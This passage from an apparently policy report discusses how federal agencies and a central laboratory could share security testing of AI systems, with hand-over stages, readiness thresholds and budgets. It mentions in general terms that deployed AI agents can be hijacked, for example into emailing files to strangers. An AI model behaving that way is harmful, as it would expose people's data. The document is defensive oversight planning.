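| Professions threatened by AI lobby it to slow the technology down | Hardly, unless agencies need its approval to buy |
| Officials settle disputes that belong to the legislature | Hardly, because agencies still decide what to deploy |
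| Government has a monopoly | Yes, if agencies may not use another tester |
| Government adopts new technology slowly | Yes |
| Congress may not provide enough money | Yes |
| Developers fear that officials will use their data against them | Less, though a regulator might still obtain the data |

Ball's point about money applies fully to the Commerce centre. His example is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls often won support from both parties, but the bureau lacked the money to enforce them properly and relied on outdated computer systems. Roll Call reports that Brian Babin, chairman of the House Science Committee, supported authorising more than $20 million a year for the Commerce centre, but the committee put off the decision.

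The point about slow technology is weaker for a specialised laboratory. Britain's institute already automates some of its attacks, and Oak Ridge runs them on a supercomputer. Ball does not count hiring among government's special disadvantages. He accepts that fixed pay scales and slow recruitment can make it harder, but notes that by most accounts the American and British institutes had hired capable people.

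Competition between testers would reduce the monopoly problem, but agencies should not choose their own testers, for the same reason that cloud companies should not choose their FedRAMP assessors. A shared laboratory could approve several private firms, assign one to each agency and repeat a sample of their tests. Ball's plan would not provide this testing, because his private bodies would certify developers rather than check whether the benefits agency's agent can email the wrong person.

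Customers can also ignore a laboratory that has no power over them, a weakness that Ball's argument does not address. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, and found that governments had given almost no evaluation body the power to act on its findings. For federal agencies, OMB could supply some of that power by requiring an agency to answer each serious finding in writing within 30 days, either by fixing the weakness or by naming the official who accepts the risk. The agency would still decide which to do.

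### Agency audit teams with central review

Caputo (2026) proposes a mix of local and central checks in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. Each agency that deploys AI would have its own audit unit. GAO and inspectors general would add outside audits, and the Commerce centre or a similar body could help set standards. A central office, perhaps the part of OMB that reviews major regulations, would examine the highest-stakes systems. Caputo wants outside checks because an internal unit may lack independence or share the blind spots of the people it audits.

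A small central staff can review the evidence if the agencies do most of the testing. If a reviewer spent one week on each of the 445 high-impact uses, ten people could cover them all in a year. But because they would be reading evidence rather than running tests, they would miss any attack that the agency's testers had not tried. The shared laboratory would still have to repeat some tests.

The agency would keep a dossier on each system covering its purpose, data, red-team results, unresolved weaknesses, monitoring plan and changes. If the agency met the audit standard, courts would presume that the technical side of its AI-assisted decisions was reasonable, although a claimant could still win by proving a specific flaw. This would give agencies a more direct self-interest in paying for testing than any of the eight cases does, but courts have not yet adopted the rule. Even without it, the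 dossier would be useful because staff who take over a system need to know which attacks their predecessors tried.

Caputo would require a new notice and an updated dossier when a change to a model materially affects outcomes, the reasons behind them or how the model treats different groups. Security retesting needs a lower threshold, because a new version could approve the same claims for the same reasons and still be much easier to hijack. Testers should therefore rerun the standard attacks on every version.

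Caputo accepts that the plan fails if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems. Costs are more likely to rise that fast with system testing, because agencies can share fewer of the results.

### Which work should stay central

A central laboratory is easiest to justify for model testing, and its drawbacks matter most for system testing, so government can divide the work by task and by agency size.

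| Task | Central laboratory | Large agency | Small agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test new models and invent attacks | Does it | Uses the results and reports new attacks | Uses the results |
| Negotiate access and run classified tests | Does it, with the NSA for classified work | Receives what its staff may see | Receives plain advice |
| Maintain test software and scoring rules | Does it | Adapts them to its own systems | Uses them through the laboratory |
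| Test a system before deployment | Does it for agencies without a team | Does it | Buys the test and defines the failures |
| Retest after a model update | Reruns standard attacks once for everyone | Retests its own files, tools and permissions | Buys the retest |
| Monitor the system and control permissions | Advises | Does it | Does it |
| Check the quality of agency testing | Does it | Supplies records | Not needed |

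Small agencies should keep buying attack tests from specialists indefinitely, preferably through prepaid allowances. They still need at least one employee who understands the system, can read a test report and has the authority to switch off a tool. If the laboratory finds that the benefits agency's AI agent will email files to strangers, someone at the agency has to turn off the agent's email access the same day.

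Large agencies will find attacks that the centre has not seen, so the agencies and the centre have to share information with each other. Roll Call reports that one of the bills the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 would have NIST set up a voluntary programme to track AI vulnerabilities and flaws. The laboratory could use such a programme to turn one agency's discovery into a test for the others. Details of working attacks on live systems would have to stay in a restricted version.

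For their own tests, large agencies could start from the guidelines and checklists that GSA and the Commerce centre are planning.

### A hand-over in three stages

Stein and colleagues found that in aviation, health care and several other fields, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information and wrote more standardised guidelines. Private auditors could then take on work that the public bodies had done themselves. Although those bodies handed work to companies rather than to other agencies, standardising before handing over also makes sense for a shared AI security laboratory, because an agency can take over a settled procedure much more easily than one that specialists are still inventing.

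The hand-over could begin with two years of joint tests led by the laboratory. During that time, the agency would hire its team and have them work on every test of its systems. Agency staff would write the threat model, since they know the claimants and the data, and would attack the system alongside the laboratory's specialists. After each test, agency staff would try to repeat the successful attacks using only the written record. If they could not, the laboratory would improve the record while its testers still remembered what they had done.

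For the next two years, the agency's team would choose the attacks, run them and write the report. To check the work, the laboratory would separately test a sample of the same systems without seeing the agency's results first.

Comparing the two sets of results also gives an estimate of how many serious weaknesses both teams missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimated total is the laboratory's count multiplied by the agency's count, divided by the number of weaknesses on both lists. For example, if the laboratory finds 12, the agency finds 10, and eight are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they have found 14, so about one probably remains. The method assumes that the teams search independently. If both rely on the same collection of attacks, they will miss some of the same weaknesses and the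 estimate will be too low.

The agency would test independently from the fifth year, with an audit every two years. The laboratory would choose which systems to retest and give the agency little notice. It would also keep supplying new attacks.

### Readiness and reversal

The agency should move to the next stage when it meets agreed requirements, not just because a date has arrived. The following thresholds are suggestions for moving to independence.

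| Requirement | Example of a pass |
|---|---|
| Skill | The team finds at least nine of ten serious weaknesses planted in a copy of a system |
| Staff | At least two people can run each routine kind of test |
| Speed | The team retests a high-impact system within ten working days of a model update |
| Containment | An agent under test cannot reach real systems or people |
| Independence | The testers do not report to the official who runs the system |
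| Money | Congress has provided the agency's share for the coming year |

When a team is allowed one miss, a test with ten planted weaknesses screens out weaker teams better than a test with five. A team that normally finds only 70 percent of planted weaknesses has about a 15 percent chance of finding at least nine of ten, but a 53 percent chance of finding at least four of five. Planting realistic weaknesses takes work, but the laboratory can reuse them with other agencies as long as nobody shares the answers.

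Government also needs a rule for when the laboratory takes testing back from an agency. The laboratory could resume testing a system if the agency is more than 30 days late with a retest, has filled fewer than half its testing posts, or lets its funding lapse, or if an audit finds a serious weakness that a routine test should have caught. The laboratory would then have another 30 days to begin. Until the test was complete, the agency would have to remove the AI agent's riskiest powers, such as sending email without approval. The agency could resume testing once it met the requirements again.

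An agency that has lost half its testers will have unspent salary money, which it could use to pay the laboratory for reimbursable work. The rule also depends on agencies reporting when they last tested each system.

The laboratory needs spare staff to take testing back from agencies when a hand-over is reversed. Suppose ten agencies do their own testing and each has a 10 percent chance of reversal in a given year. The laboratory would then take back an average of one agency a year. If it has spare staff for only one, it will have too few in about 26 percent of years. With enough for two, that falls to about 7 percent. These figures assume that reversals are independent of one another. A government-wide hiring freeze could affect all ten agencies and the laboratory at once, and agencies would then have to restrict or switch off some systems until testing resumed.

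### A five-year budget for one agency

Suppose a large department's testing team costs $4 million a year, which might pay for 12 specialists at $250,000 each and leave $1 million for computing, software and training. At the central laboratory's invented cost of $75,000 per test, the same money would buy 53 tests. A department that needs far fewer should probably remain a customer of the laboratory.

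The central funder would pay the team's full cost for two years, then 60 percent, 30 percent and nothing. If the team started in October 2028, the schedule would look like this:

| Year starting | Stage | Central share | Central funder pays | Agency pays | Agency begins its budget request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2028 | Joint tests | 100% | $4.0 million | $0 | Not needed |
| October 2029 | Joint tests | 100% | $4.0 million | $0 | Not needed |
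| October 2030 | Agency leads, laboratory checks | 60% | $2.4 million | $1.6 million | Spring 2029 |
| October 2031 | Agency leads, laboratory checks | 30% | $1.2 million | $2.8 million | Spring 2030 |
| October 2032 | Independent, with audits | 0% | $0 | $4.0 million | Spring 2031 |
| Five-year total | | | $11.6 million | $8.4 million | |

The agency has to start requesting its first $1.6 million about six months after the team begins work, when some of the posts may still be empty. It has to start requesting the full $4 million after leading tests for only about six months. The laboratory should therefore assess the team in early 2031, so that before the agency settles its figures, it knows whether independence in October 2032 is realistic. In spring 2027, the central funder has to start its own request for the first year's funding.

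With 3 percent annual inflation, the same team would cost about $4.5 million in its fifth year. An agency that had budgeted only $4 million would have to cut about two specialists just as it became independent.

The work could continue under a stopgap budget. With a law like the one Congress passed in September 2026, the central funder and the agency would usually keep the previous year's funding. In October 2030 the agency would have nothing for the team, but the central funder would still have $4 million. That would be enough only if the central funder had not already promised the $1.6 million to another agency.

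The danger is greater when Congress funds the central funder and the agency in different spending bills. It might pass the bill that cuts the central share to $2.4 million but leave the agency on stopgap funding. The team would then be $1.6 million short, or 40 percent of its budget. A similar mismatch in October 2032 would leave the team with $2.8 million, 30 percent short. To prevent this, Congress could provide a reserve and let the central funder use it to keep paying until the agency's money arrives.

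The $11.6 million covers only the agency's team, so the laboratory needs its own budget for model testing, new attacks, audits and reversals. If ten large agencies started together, their teams would cost the central funder $40 million in each of the first two years. Starting two agencies each year would cost the same $116 million in total but reduce the annual peak to $23.2 million. It would also let the laboratory improve its training before the later agencies arrived, and its specialists would not have to teach ten new teams at once.
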